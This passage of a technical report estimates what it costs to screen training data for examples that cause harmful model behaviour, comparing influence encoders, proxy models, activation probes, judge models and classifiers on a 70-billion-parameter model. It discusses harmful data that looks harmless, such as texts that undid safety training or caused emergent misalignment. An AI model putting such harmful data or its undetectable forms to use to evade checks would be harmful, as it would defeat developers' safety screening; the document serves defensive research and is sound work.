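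Gradient and activation screens gain less from this trend. Cheaper hardware helps every method, but much of the algorithmic saving comes from getting the same performance out of a smaller or more efficient model. A developer can switch to a smaller judge once one is good enough, but gradients normally have to come from the model under study, so they cost more to compute as that model gets larger.

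## Influcoder and proxy models: estimating influence with a smaller network

A developer can reduce the compute for a gradient screen by distilling the gradient scores into a small model, or by computing every gradient on a proxy, a smaller stand-in for the target model.

### Training an encoder to predict influence

*Influcoder*, published by Kachler, Sileo and Denis in June 2026, trains an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a vector called an embedding. The method has four steps:

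1. Compute the target model's LoRA gradients for a sample of training examples and a sample of queries, using only the answers.
2. Project the gradients and take the cosine between each training example and each query. These cosines are the scores to imitate.
3. Train the encoder until the cosines between its embeddings reproduce those scores.
4. Run the encoder over the whole pool and rank the examples by the cosine between their embeddings and those of the queries.

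The training loss is

loss = α · (1 − r) + (1 − α) · KL

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true scores in a batch. The top of the ranking matters most for a screen, but r gives it no special weight, so the KL term penalises errors among each query's most influential examples. The weight α was 0.5.

The target scores are a simple form of influence, computed from one checkpoint without curvature. Projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions adds little more error. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, scores from gradients projected to 8,192 dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with scores from the full gradients.

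Once the encoder is trained, scoring takes about as much compute as running a classifier trained on a judge model's labels. The encoders have 68 to 400 million parameters, similar in size to the classifiers used on FineWeb and in Deep Ignorance. The smallest produces 512 numbers per example, which at four bytes per number takes about two gigabytes for a million examples. A developer can store these embeddings and search them again with new queries of a similar kind.

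### Speed and accuracy

In their main test, Kachler and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples by influence on reasoning questions, with Qwen3-4B as the target. The 68-million-parameter encoder scored examples 35 times faster than LoGra on the target and 18 times faster than LoGra on Qwen3-1.7B. Based on FLOP counts, it should be nearly 120 times faster than LoGra on the target, so it probably leaves much of the GPU idle.

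After training on only 300 samples, the encoder matched the target model's ranking better than LESS or LoGra did when run on either of two smaller Qwen3 models. However, the correct ranking in this test was based on the cosine similarity between LoRA gradients, which Influcoder is trained to reproduce. LESS and LoGra define influence differently, so they would probably score below perfect even when run on the target model itself.

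Two more tests come from *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods. One is the search, mentioned earlier, for 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. A harder version also includes safe answers to toxic requests. The other is to find which of 5,473 training texts taught the model each of 66 false facts. *DATE-LM* swaps names in the texts, such as Google for Microsoft, to make word matching less useful. The target was Pythia-1B, and the encoder had 400 million parameters.

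| Method | Toxicity, average precision | Toxicity with safe answers added | Time for the harder version | Facts, share found in the top 50 | Time for facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.758 | 0.659 | 4,801 s | 0.499 | 2,607 s |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.689 | 0.631 | 1,373 s | 0.493 | 889 s |
| Influcoder | 0.714 | 0.646 | 126 s + 247 s set-up | 0.460 | 7 s + 462 s set-up |
| Same encoder, untrained | 0.554 | 0.544 | 126 s | 0.279 | 8 s |

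Including set-up time, Influcoder was 13 times faster than LESS on the harder toxicity test and almost as accurate. It was less than four times faster on that test, and about twice as fast on the facts test, than plain cosine similarity between gradients, the method closest to the scores Influcoder learned from.

Influcoder also found toxic examples slightly better than the plain cosine did. Because Influcoder imitates the cosine, closer imitation can't explain this improvement. Some of the accuracy probably comes from the encoder's prior knowledge of language, or from its training sample, which included text from two datasets of toxic and harmful conversations. A developer who has such examples could train the same encoder to separate toxic from harmless text without computing any gradients. Kachler and colleagues don't report that baseline, so it is unclear how much the gradients add.

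The facts test is better evidence that the encoder learned something about influence. Training closed about 85% of the gap between the untrained encoder and the cosine similarity of gradients, although the encoder was trained on other texts from the same dataset as the test.

An encoder that reproduces gradient scores well will also reproduce their errors. Jiao and colleagues found that gradient methods often misclassify safe refusals as toxic answers because the two are similar in style. Averaged over three toxicity datasets with safe answers mixed in, LESS on Pythia-1B had an average precision of 0.515, compared with 0.817 for the WildGuard classifier.

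### When the set-up pays for itself

Suppose a gradient takes time g per example and an encoder pass takes time e. The developer computes gradients for m sample texts, including queries, and trains the encoder for time T. Scoring a pool of n examples with the encoder is faster than computing all the gradients if

m·g + T + n·e < n·g

which gives a break-even point of

n = (m·g + T) / (g − e)

When running the encoder is much faster than computing gradients, this is close to m + T/g, so the pool has to exceed the sample by roughly the number of gradients the developer could have computed while the encoder was training.

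For the harder toxicity test, setting up the encoder took 247 seconds. It then took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.135 for the cosine method, so it makes up the set-up time after about 2,000 examples (247 / 0.123). The figure is about 2,600 for the easier version and 2,900 for facts. The sample in the facts test also contained 2,900 texts, so computing their gradients must have taken nearly all of the set-up time. Compared with LESS, which is slower than the cosine method, the encoder makes up the set-up time after 500 to 1,000 examples.

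In their main test, Kachler and colleagues put the encoder's break-even point at 7,100 examples against LESS and 25,000 against LoGra, with both baselines running on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Based on the two LoGra speed ratios, the break-even point against LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter target would be about 12,600 examples. At a million examples, the encoder would be only about 25 times faster than LoGra on that target, because set-up would still take almost a third of the encoder's total time.

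A fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples is therefore near or below break-even, depending on the gradient method, while one of several hundred thousand is well above it. This calculation assumes a fixed sample size, but a more varied pool probably needs a larger sample. Retraining the target may also require new gradients.

The set-up cost also depends on how a developer obtains the scores. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called AirRep on the measured effects of retraining instead of on gradients. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of 10,000 small subsets of data, recorded its loss on other examples after each run, and trained the 30-million-parameter encoder to predict which subsets helped most.

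A smaller version of this training set is enough for AirRep to match LoGra at a similar vector size. Even so, AirRep catches up with LoGra in the number of examples scored only after 5.6 A100-hours, when both have scored about 475,000. After 24 hours, AirRep can have scored over 100 million examples, compared with about two million for LoGra.

AirRep needs a larger set-up, but it can correct errors in the gradient scores instead of copying them. Its LDS, the correlation with the results of retraining, averaged 0.262 on four fine-tuning datasets, compared with 0.185 for LoGra and 0.077 for the untrained encoder. About a quarter of AirRep's score comes from a step that weights the examples in a group against one another, which a screen that ranks examples one at a time can't use directly.

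### Computing gradients on a smaller model

A proxy can be an existing smaller model from the same family, which needs no special training. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets to test whether small and large models respond to data in the same way. Changing the dataset shifted the average losses of a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model similarly, although the smaller one used 175 times less compute. The match was weaker for an even smaller model on two question-answering tests, and on one of them it varied from question to question.

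This supports using small models to compare whole datasets, but a screen has to rank individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues tested individual attribution scores only on image classifiers, where using proxies a thousand times smaller than the target lowered the LDS from 0.21 to 0.19. When they used proxies to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter language model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's training compute was down to a quarter of the target's, which means roughly half as many parameters.

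Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, build the proxy from the target itself. Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix W with the product of two thin matrices, X and Y. Standard compression chooses X and Y to bring XY as close to W as possible, treating all errors alike. IProX instead minimises

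‖ S^(1/2) · (W − XY) · A^(1/2) ‖²

where A and S are the averages of activations and output gradients that EK-FAC also uses. The weighting makes errors count more where activations are usually large and where the loss is most sensitive.

A short training stage then adjusts X and Y so that their gradients point the same way as the target's gradients projected into the smaller space. A second loss term keeps the proxy's predictions close to the target's. The two stages together use 1% of the dataset.

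Chen, Qi and colleagues used each proxy to pick the most useful 5% of Dolly, then fine-tuned the full-size target on that selection. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average score on three benchmarks was 49.05 when the target itself was used to select the data and 47.35 when the existing 1-billion-parameter Llama was used. With IProX proxies, the score was 48.97 at 2.5 billion parameters, 47.94 at 1.8 billion and 47.54 at 1.3 billion. There is no baseline using randomly selected data, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of gradient selection each proxy kept.

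Computing influence took about 90 minutes on one GPU with the target model and 40 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. IProX took 43 to 51 minutes, including five to seven to build the proxy, so the abstract's claim of cutting computing time by "more than half" holds only at the fast end of this range. If the most compressed proxy was also the fastest, the claim applies to the proxy that barely beat the existing small model.

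The building time may also leave out the search for training settings. Chen, Qi and colleagues tried three learning rates and four weights for the prediction term. If the published three to five minutes of training covers a single run, trying all 12 combinations would take 36 to 60 minutes and use up most or all of the saving on a dataset the size of Dolly. A developer who reuses their settings would avoid this search.

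Compression also has a limit, because IProX leaves the embedding and output layers whole, and earlier work found that quality drops sharply when the rank of the compressed matrices falls below about a tenth of the original. A proxy of this kind can roughly halve the time, whereas an encoder's advantage grows with the size of the target. The two methods could be combined by using a proxy to supply the gradients for an encoder's training sample. This is plausible because AirRep's encoder learned only from a 0.5-billion-parameter model but predicted the effects of training on models of up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient methods.

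### Do the proxy's rankings match the target's?

Chen, Qi and colleagues compare the proxy's influence ranking directly with the target's only for a four-layer toy network on synthetic data, where their compression preserved the ranking much better than standard compression did. For the language models, they measured how well the selected data matched the benchmark, how varied it was, and the scores after fine-tuning. None of these measures shows whether a proxy and its target rank the same examples highly. On Qwen2-7B, a proxy chose slightly better data than the target did, so a good benchmark score doesn't require close agreement between their rankings.

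They also derive an upper bound on how much compression can change influence. The bound applies to small changes in one layer and loosens as the queries become less like the training data. This is a problem for emergent misalignment, where the queries and the training data can have little in common.

Kachler and colleagues left IProX out of their comparison because its scores matched LoRA influence too poorly. IProX uses gradients for all the compressed weights, so the mismatch may come from its different definition of influence rather than from the proxy. But Paulo and colleagues found low and sometimes negative correlations between different models' rankings of bad advice, which is a reason to check any proxy against its target.

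### What an encoder can learn from text

For a fixed model and query, an example's influence depends only on its text, so an encoder could in principle predict it exactly. But a small encoder trained on a few thousand examples will mostly learn obvious patterns in the text, such as subject, style and format.

*Influcoder* reports one test of how far these patterns carry over. An encoder trained on Dolly had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the target's influence scores on Dolly. On FineWeb's web pages, which it hadn't trained on, the correlation fell to 0.06, making its ranking almost useless. AirRep did better on new data, with a higher LDS than LoGra on three datasets it hadn't trained on, but all three were fine-tuning sets.

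The training sample also needs to contain the kind of harm the developer is looking for. Sun and colleagues checked whether the training example ranked highest for a safe or unsafe answer had the same safety label as the answer. The labels matched 87.2% of the time with AirRep and 90.6% with the untrained encoder. They suggest that this is because AirRep's training conversations contained no harmful content. If harmful examples are rare, a random sample of 3,000 may contain none, so the developer would have to add some.

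A small model can handle web text if it trains on it. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu et al., 2025) trains a scoring model together with a small proxy on C4. The proxy learns from examples weighted by their scores, and the researchers adjust the scoring model to reduce the proxy's loss on separate validation text. They then score the corpus and keep the top 20%. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this selection reached a given performance 1.7 times as fast as one trained on data chosen by MATES, an earlier method that also uses a small model to predict influence. The researchers repeat the process as pretraining continues because the most useful data changes.

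Jiao and colleagues compared the compute of such methods for choosing pretraining data. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, total compute was 1.07 times that of training on a random selection, compared with 1.13 times for MATES and 11 times for gradient cosines. Predicting influence can therefore take almost as little compute as using a classifier, but it chose no better data. MATES matched the classifier early in training and was half a point behind later.

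The aim of these pretraining experiments is to find text that improves a model in general. Neither Influcoder nor IProX has been tested on harmful data that looks harmless, such as the lists and maths questions that undid a model's safety training or the number sequences in subliminal learning. The toxic examples in the Influcoder tests are recognisable as toxic from their text, and Kachler and colleagues didn't retrain a model without the examples Influcoder flagged.

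A developer can check an encoder by computing the target model's gradients for a few hundred random examples and comparing the resulting ranking with the encoder's, though such a sample may miss rare harmful examples. Another option is to use the target's gradients to rescore the top 5% of examples in the encoder's ranking. At the speeds in Influcoder's main test, this would take about 8% of the time of a full gradient pass, plus set-up. But like filtering by shared words, it would miss any harmful example that the encoder ranks low.

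## What each screen would cost on a pretraining corpus and on a fine-tuning set

The costs measured so far come from different models, datasets, chips and price lists, so they aren't directly comparable. The estimates below therefore all use a dense model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the larger Llama 3. Budget A is for screening a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the figure Choe and colleagues give for Llama 3. Budget B is for screening a fine-tuning set of one million examples of 500 tokens each.

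### Prices in October 2026

Rental prices for an H100 differ almost fivefold between vendors. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, with prepaid capacity from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, at $5.97. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals from neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

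The budgets use $2.74 because it reflects what customers paid and gives more weight to large rentals. It is close to the $2.82 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many vendors. That index fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 until March 2026, so waiting for cheaper GPUs over those months would have saved nothing. SemiAnalysis lists some H100 capacity as sold out from February to April 2026, so a developer who needs thousands of GPUs at once may have to pay more than the average.

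Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists storage at $15 per terabyte per month. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists $60 for a service that also searches the stored vectors. The budgets for commercial judge models still use GPT-5's 2025 prices, which probably overstate the current cost of applying a simple rubric.

### Budget A: 15 trillion tokens

Assume that an H100 reaches 400 trillion FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated peak. For a full gradient of every document, the calculation is:

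- **Compute:** 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **Time:** 6.3 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 4.375 million H100-hours
- **Cost:** 4.375 million × $2.74 ≈ $12.0 million

The other rows are calculated the same way. N is the size of the model under study and J is the size of the judge. The corpus has 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. The last column compares each screen with one training run on the same corpus, which also takes 6N per token.

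| Screen | FLOP per token | H100-hours | Cost | Share of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 6N | 4,375,000 | $12.0 million | 100% |
| Projected gradients, as in LoGra | 4N | 2,917,000 | $8.0 million | 67% |
| Activation projection, last layer | 2N | 1,458,000 | $4.0 million | 33% |
| Activation projection, middle layer | N | 729,000 | $2.0 million | 17% |
| 8B judge, 1,000-token rubric read each time | 4J | 333,000 | $913,000 | 7.6% |
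| 8B judge, rubric kept in memory | 2J | 167,000 | $457,000 | 3.8% |
| Encoder or classifier, 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 8,300 | $23,000 | 0.19% |
| Classifier, 100 million parameters | 0.2 billion | 2,100 | $5,700 | 0.05% |

The full gradient pass in the first row would take 18 days on 10,000 H100s, which couldn't be used for training during that time. It would also need a lot of memory. One example's full gradient takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, more than the 80 gigabytes an H100 holds. EK-FAC's record of the curvature would take up roughly another terabyte, spread over at least 14 GPUs. A developer working at this scale would therefore probably project the gradients, which makes $8.0 million the more realistic figure.

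The judge rows are for a judge that answers with a single token. If the judge instead writes 150 tokens per document, at an eighth of the speed it reads, the writing adds $548,000, which is more than the reading costs. A commercial judge at GPT-5's prices would cost between $10 million and $240 million, depending mostly on how much it writes, so it could cost more than computing every gradient.

The set-up cost is small compared with any of these figures except the classifier's. If a developer had GPT-5 label 460,000 pages, the number Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb-Edu, with a 1,000-token rubric and a 150-token answer for each page, the labels would cost about $1,800. That is roughly a third of the cost of running the classifier over the corpus.

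### Keeping a gradient index

The gradient rows don't include storage. A developer who wants to run new queries later must also keep an index, whose size depends on the method.

| Index | Per token | 15 trillion tokens | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF, small setting, as measured on Apertus-70B | 0.18 KB | 2.8 PB | $42,000 |
| TrackStar, as measured on an 8B model | 0.6 KB | 9 PB | $135,000 |
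| LoGra, as measured on an 8B model | 3.5 KB | 52 PB | $790,000 |

The LoGra figure is too low for a 70-billion-parameter model, because LoGra stores a separate vector for each weight matrix and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, compared with 32 in the 8-billion-parameter version. At the same projection size, LoGra's index would grow to about 130 petabytes and cost $2 million a month to store. After four months, storage would have cost as much as recomputing the projected gradients. TrackStar's index would take about five years to reach that point, and by then the developer will almost certainly have replaced the model.

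Cloudflare offers a cheaper storage tier at $10 per terabyte per month, but charges another $10 for every terabyte the customer reads. A full search reads the whole index, so each search of a 9-petabyte index would cost $90,000 on this tier. The cheaper tier saves money only if the developer searches less than once every two months.

With a service built for vector search, uploading and storing the index would cost far more than querying it. At AWS's rate for large indexes, $0.0004 per terabyte, one query over 9 petabytes would cost about $3.60. Uploading the index would cost $1.8 million, and storing it would cost $540,000 a month. AWS also bills for four bytes per number, which would double the bill for LoGra's two-byte vectors. The service returns only the closest matches, up to 10,000 in AWS's examples, which is far too few for a developer who wants to remove the worst 1% of 15 billion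 documents. Those examples use vectors of 1,024 numbers, while TrackStar's have 65,536, so a developer would probably have to split each TrackStar vector.

None of this applies to a developer with a fixed list of behaviours, who needs to keep only the scores. One four-byte score for each of the 15 billion documents takes up 60 gigabytes, which costs about a dollar a month to store.

### Budget B: one million examples

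The fine-tuning set has 500 million tokens, 1/30,000 as many as the corpus, and most of the costs shrink by the same factor. The last column multiplies each cost by ten, in case the hardware or software performs much worse than the FLOP count implies.

| Screen | H100-hours | Cost | Cost if ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradients at four checkpoints | 389 | $1,070 | $10,700 |
| Full gradients | 146 | $400 | $4,000 |
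| Projected gradients | 97 | $270 | $2,700 |
| Activation projection, last layer | 49 | $130 | $1,300 |
| Activation projection, middle layer | 24 | $67 | $670 |
| 8B judge, 1,000-token rubric read each time | 17 | $46 | $460 |
| 8B judge, rubric kept in memory | 5.6 | $15 | $150 |
| Classifier, 100 million parameters | 0.07 | $0.19 | $2 |

Measured runs suggest the tenfold allowance is usually more than enough. Li and colleagues needed about 95 H200-hours per million examples to compute projected gradients for Apertus-70B, close to the 97 in the table. The cost of running LESS on OLMo 2 7B, scaled up to 70 billion parameters, is about $4,600 per million answers, four times the figure in the first row. Only the slowest software exceeds the allowance. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured for influence functions on a 7-billion-parameter model, a million examples on this model would take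 about 3,200 GPU-hours and cost $8,800.

The cost of a commercial judge model varies more. At the price per rating on OLMo 2, a million ratings would cost $660. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, the same million ratings would cost about $3,400 with a 1,000-token rubric and a 150-token answer for each example, and adding 1,200 tokens of hidden reasoning per example would raise that to $15,400. The most expensive screen for a fine-tuning set may be a judge model that generates long reasoning before each answer.

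LoGra's vectors for Apertus took about half a megabyte per example, so storing an index of a million examples would cost about $8 a month.

Set-up can cost more than scoring. The judgements needed to find 150 prompts that triggered one narrow behaviour in OLMo 2 cost about $2,100, 16 times as much as the activation projection here. For a broad trait, the judgements needed to build a persona vector cost only about $1.

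### Assumptions that change the order

The GPU price changes the cost of every self-hosted screen by the same proportion. At the highest listed rate, full gradients in Budget A would cost $30.5 million instead of $12.0 million, still 26 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter judge. Several other assumptions can change which screen is cheapest.

Screening for more behaviours adds little to the cost of a gradient or activation pass, but a judge model has to process the whole corpus again for each new rubric. In Budget A, a judge with nine rubrics would cost more than an activation projection at the last layer, and one with 18 would cost more than projected gradients. A developer who knows all the rubrics in advance can avoid most of the extra cost by having the judge give several ratings in one pass, as *propella-1* did with 18 properties.

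Classifiers keep their advantage even when developers add rubrics one at a time. With a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, a developer can save the embeddings and, for each later rubric, collect new labels and fit a new regression without rerunning the embedding model. At 512 four-byte numbers per document, the embeddings would take up 31 terabytes and cost about $460 a month to store.

Computing projected gradients at four checkpoints, as LESS does, raises their cost in Budget A to $32 million, more than two and a half times the cost of a training run. For the fine-tuning set, the extra checkpoints add only $800, which is easier to justify if they improve the ranking.

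Projected gradients from an 8-billion-parameter proxy would cost $913,000 in Budget A. That is less than half the cost of an activation projection at the middle layer of the full model, and twice the cost of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The cost ranking of gradients, activations and judges therefore depends on which model each one runs on. The proxy is a useful substitute only if it ranks documents as the full model would, and the tests on bad advice give reason to doubt that it does.

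A mixture-of-experts model also lowers the cost of gradients and activations, and doesn't require a proxy. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so full gradients for a model like it would cost $6.3 million on this corpus. The judge would cost the same.

The cost of an activation screen is proportional to the depth at which the forward pass stops. Kowal and colleagues took their persona vectors at layer 20 of 28, and stopping at the same relative depth would cost $2.9 million in Budget A. To match the cost of the 8-billion-parameter judge, the probe would have to sit at about layer 9 of 80. Directions for traits such as malice may not be usable that early, but a test on a few thousand examples would settle this before the full run.

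**Generated answers.** If the answers that the model writes for a projection difference average 250 tokens, and it writes at an eighth of the speed it reads, the writing would cost $530 in Budget B and the whole screen about $670. That is more than either projected or full gradients at a single checkpoint. Kowal and colleagues found that gradients cost more, but they used slow gradient software. An activation screen that generates text is not clearly cheaper than efficient gradients. The shortcut in *DataShield* brings the cost back down to about $130.

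Small models often run far below a GPU's peak speed. The FineWeb-Edu classifier took 6,000 H100-hours to process 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 2,300 estimated from its FLOP count, so it ran at only 15% of the chips' peak. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* took more than 50 times as long as its FLOP count implies. At that rate, the smallest classifier in Budget A would cost about $300,000, which is still less than the 8-billion-parameter judge, but no longer by a wide margin.

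### Computing gradients for a shortlist

A developer can have a classifier read the whole corpus and compute gradients only for the documents it ranks highest. If the classifier keeps a share k of the corpus, the total is

cost = classifier pass + k × full gradient pass

With k = 1%, that is $5,700 + 0.01 × $12.0 million, or about $126,000. With k = 0.1%, it is about $18,000. Even the 1% shortlist contains 150 billion tokens, nearly as much text as all of C4, but a TrackStar index for it would cost only $1,350 a month.

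When the first stage is expensive, it affects the total cost more than the size of the shortlist does. With the 8-billion-parameter judge as the first stage and a 1% shortlist, the total is $577,000, a fifth of it for gradients. With a last-layer projection on the full model instead, the total is $4.1 million, nearly all of it for the projection.

The saving comes at the price of recall. The second stage can't recover a document that the first has discarded, so

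total recall = recall of first stage × recall of second stage

Suppose that one document in 100,000 contributes to the behaviour, or 150,000 documents in the corpus, and that gradients identify 90% of the contributing documents they score. The classifier's recall figures in this table are also assumptions, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Share kept | Cost | Recall of classifier | Harmful documents in the shortlist | Found by gradients |
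|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $18,000 | 50% | 75,000 | 67,500 (45%) |
| 1% | $126,000 | 80% | 120,000 | 108,000 (72%) |
| 5% | $605,000 | 95% | 142,500 | 128,250 (86%) |
| Everything, no classifier | $12.0 million | – | 150,000 | 135,000 (90%) |

Perfect gradients would raise the total in the second row only from 72% to 80%. Widening the shortlist to 5% would raise it more, but the cost of each extra harmful document found rises steeply as the shortlist grows. Each one costs about $2.70 when going from 0.1% to 1%, about $24 when going from 1% to 5%, and about $1,700 when scoring everything else.

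A first stage can come close to full recall when the target has a distinctive vocabulary, as with the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*. That list flagged about 8% of the pretraining data. Computing full gradients for the same share of this corpus would cost $960,000.

Screening for harm that doesn't show in the text costs much more. If the classifier ranks such documents no better than chance, a 1% shortlist contains 1% of them. To score 80% of them, the developer would have to compute gradients for 80% of the corpus, at a cost of $9.6 million. The encoder in *Influcoder* performed close to chance at ranking web pages it hadn't trained on.

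A developer can estimate how many harmful documents the classifier wrongly rejects by scoring a random sample of its rejects. In the 1% row, the classifier rejects 30,000 harmful documents, or about two in every million rejects. Computing full gradients for a sample of ten million would cost about $8,000, and the sample should include about 20 of the harmful ones. That is enough for a rough estimate, provided the gradients can distinguish those 20 from the millions of harmless documents. EK-FAC agreed only weakly with retraining on GPT-2, which is a reason to doubt that they could do so reliably.

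For the fine-tuning set, a shortlist saves at most $400, the cost of a full gradient pass, or $4,000 with the tenfold allowance. That saving is too small to justify limiting recall.

### The price of confirmation

To confirm that the suspect examples caused the behaviour, the developer has to retrain without them. Removing 1% of the data barely changes the cost of training, so each retraining run costs about as much as a full gradient pass, which is $12.0 million in Budget A and $400 in Budget B.

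In Budget A, the choice of screen therefore affects the total less than the table of screens suggests. Screening and retraining once costs $12.0 million with the small classifier and $20.0 million with projected gradients. As a screen alone, the classifier is 2,100 times cheaper than full gradients, but with retraining included, its total is only 40% lower than that of projected gradients. If the developer planned to train a new model anyway, the retraining adds no cost and the classifier's full cost advantage applies.

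Weaker tests cost much less. A developer who saved a checkpoint 95% of the way through pretraining could repeat the last 5% without the suspect documents for about $600,000, but would learn only about documents that appear in that stretch. The developer could also train small models on filtered and unfiltered text. At $2.74 an hour, a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $60,000, and one like the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the FineWeb tests about $6,800. This second test relies on the small model learning the behaviour from the same kind of text as the large one, which it may not do, because Grosse and colleagues found that influential text changes with model size.

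The cheapest test is to fine-tune the finished model on the flagged documents instead of removing them from the training data. For 150,000 documents, one run takes about 44 H100-hours and costs $120. Twelve runs on flagged documents and 12 on random documents for comparison cost $2,900. A difference between the two groups would show that the flagged documents can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so during pretraining.

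Fine-tuning sets make proper confirmation possible, because the developer can afford to repeat it. The number of runs depends on the size of the effect and on how much results vary between runs. In the OLMo 2 experiments, the untouched dataset and three random removals gave harmful-answer rates with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

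n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

training runs, where σ is that standard deviation. The probe's lead over the judge after 30,000 pairs were gone was 0.75 points, which would take about 15 runs for each ranking. For the model in Budget B, those 30 runs would cost $12,000, about 30 times as much as computing every gradient once. The drop from 7.6% to around 3% that both rankings produced is so much larger that one run of each is enough to see it. Four observations give only a rough value for σ, so these counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

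A full comparison of three rankings and a random control, with 15 runs at each of three sizes, produces 180 models and costs about $72,000. Judging 12,000 answers from each model, as Xiao and Aranguri did, adds $8 per model at their price per rating. All the screens in the table for Budget B together cost about $2,000. A developer who only wants a safer model can retrain once instead, but a small improvement from a single run may be due to chance.
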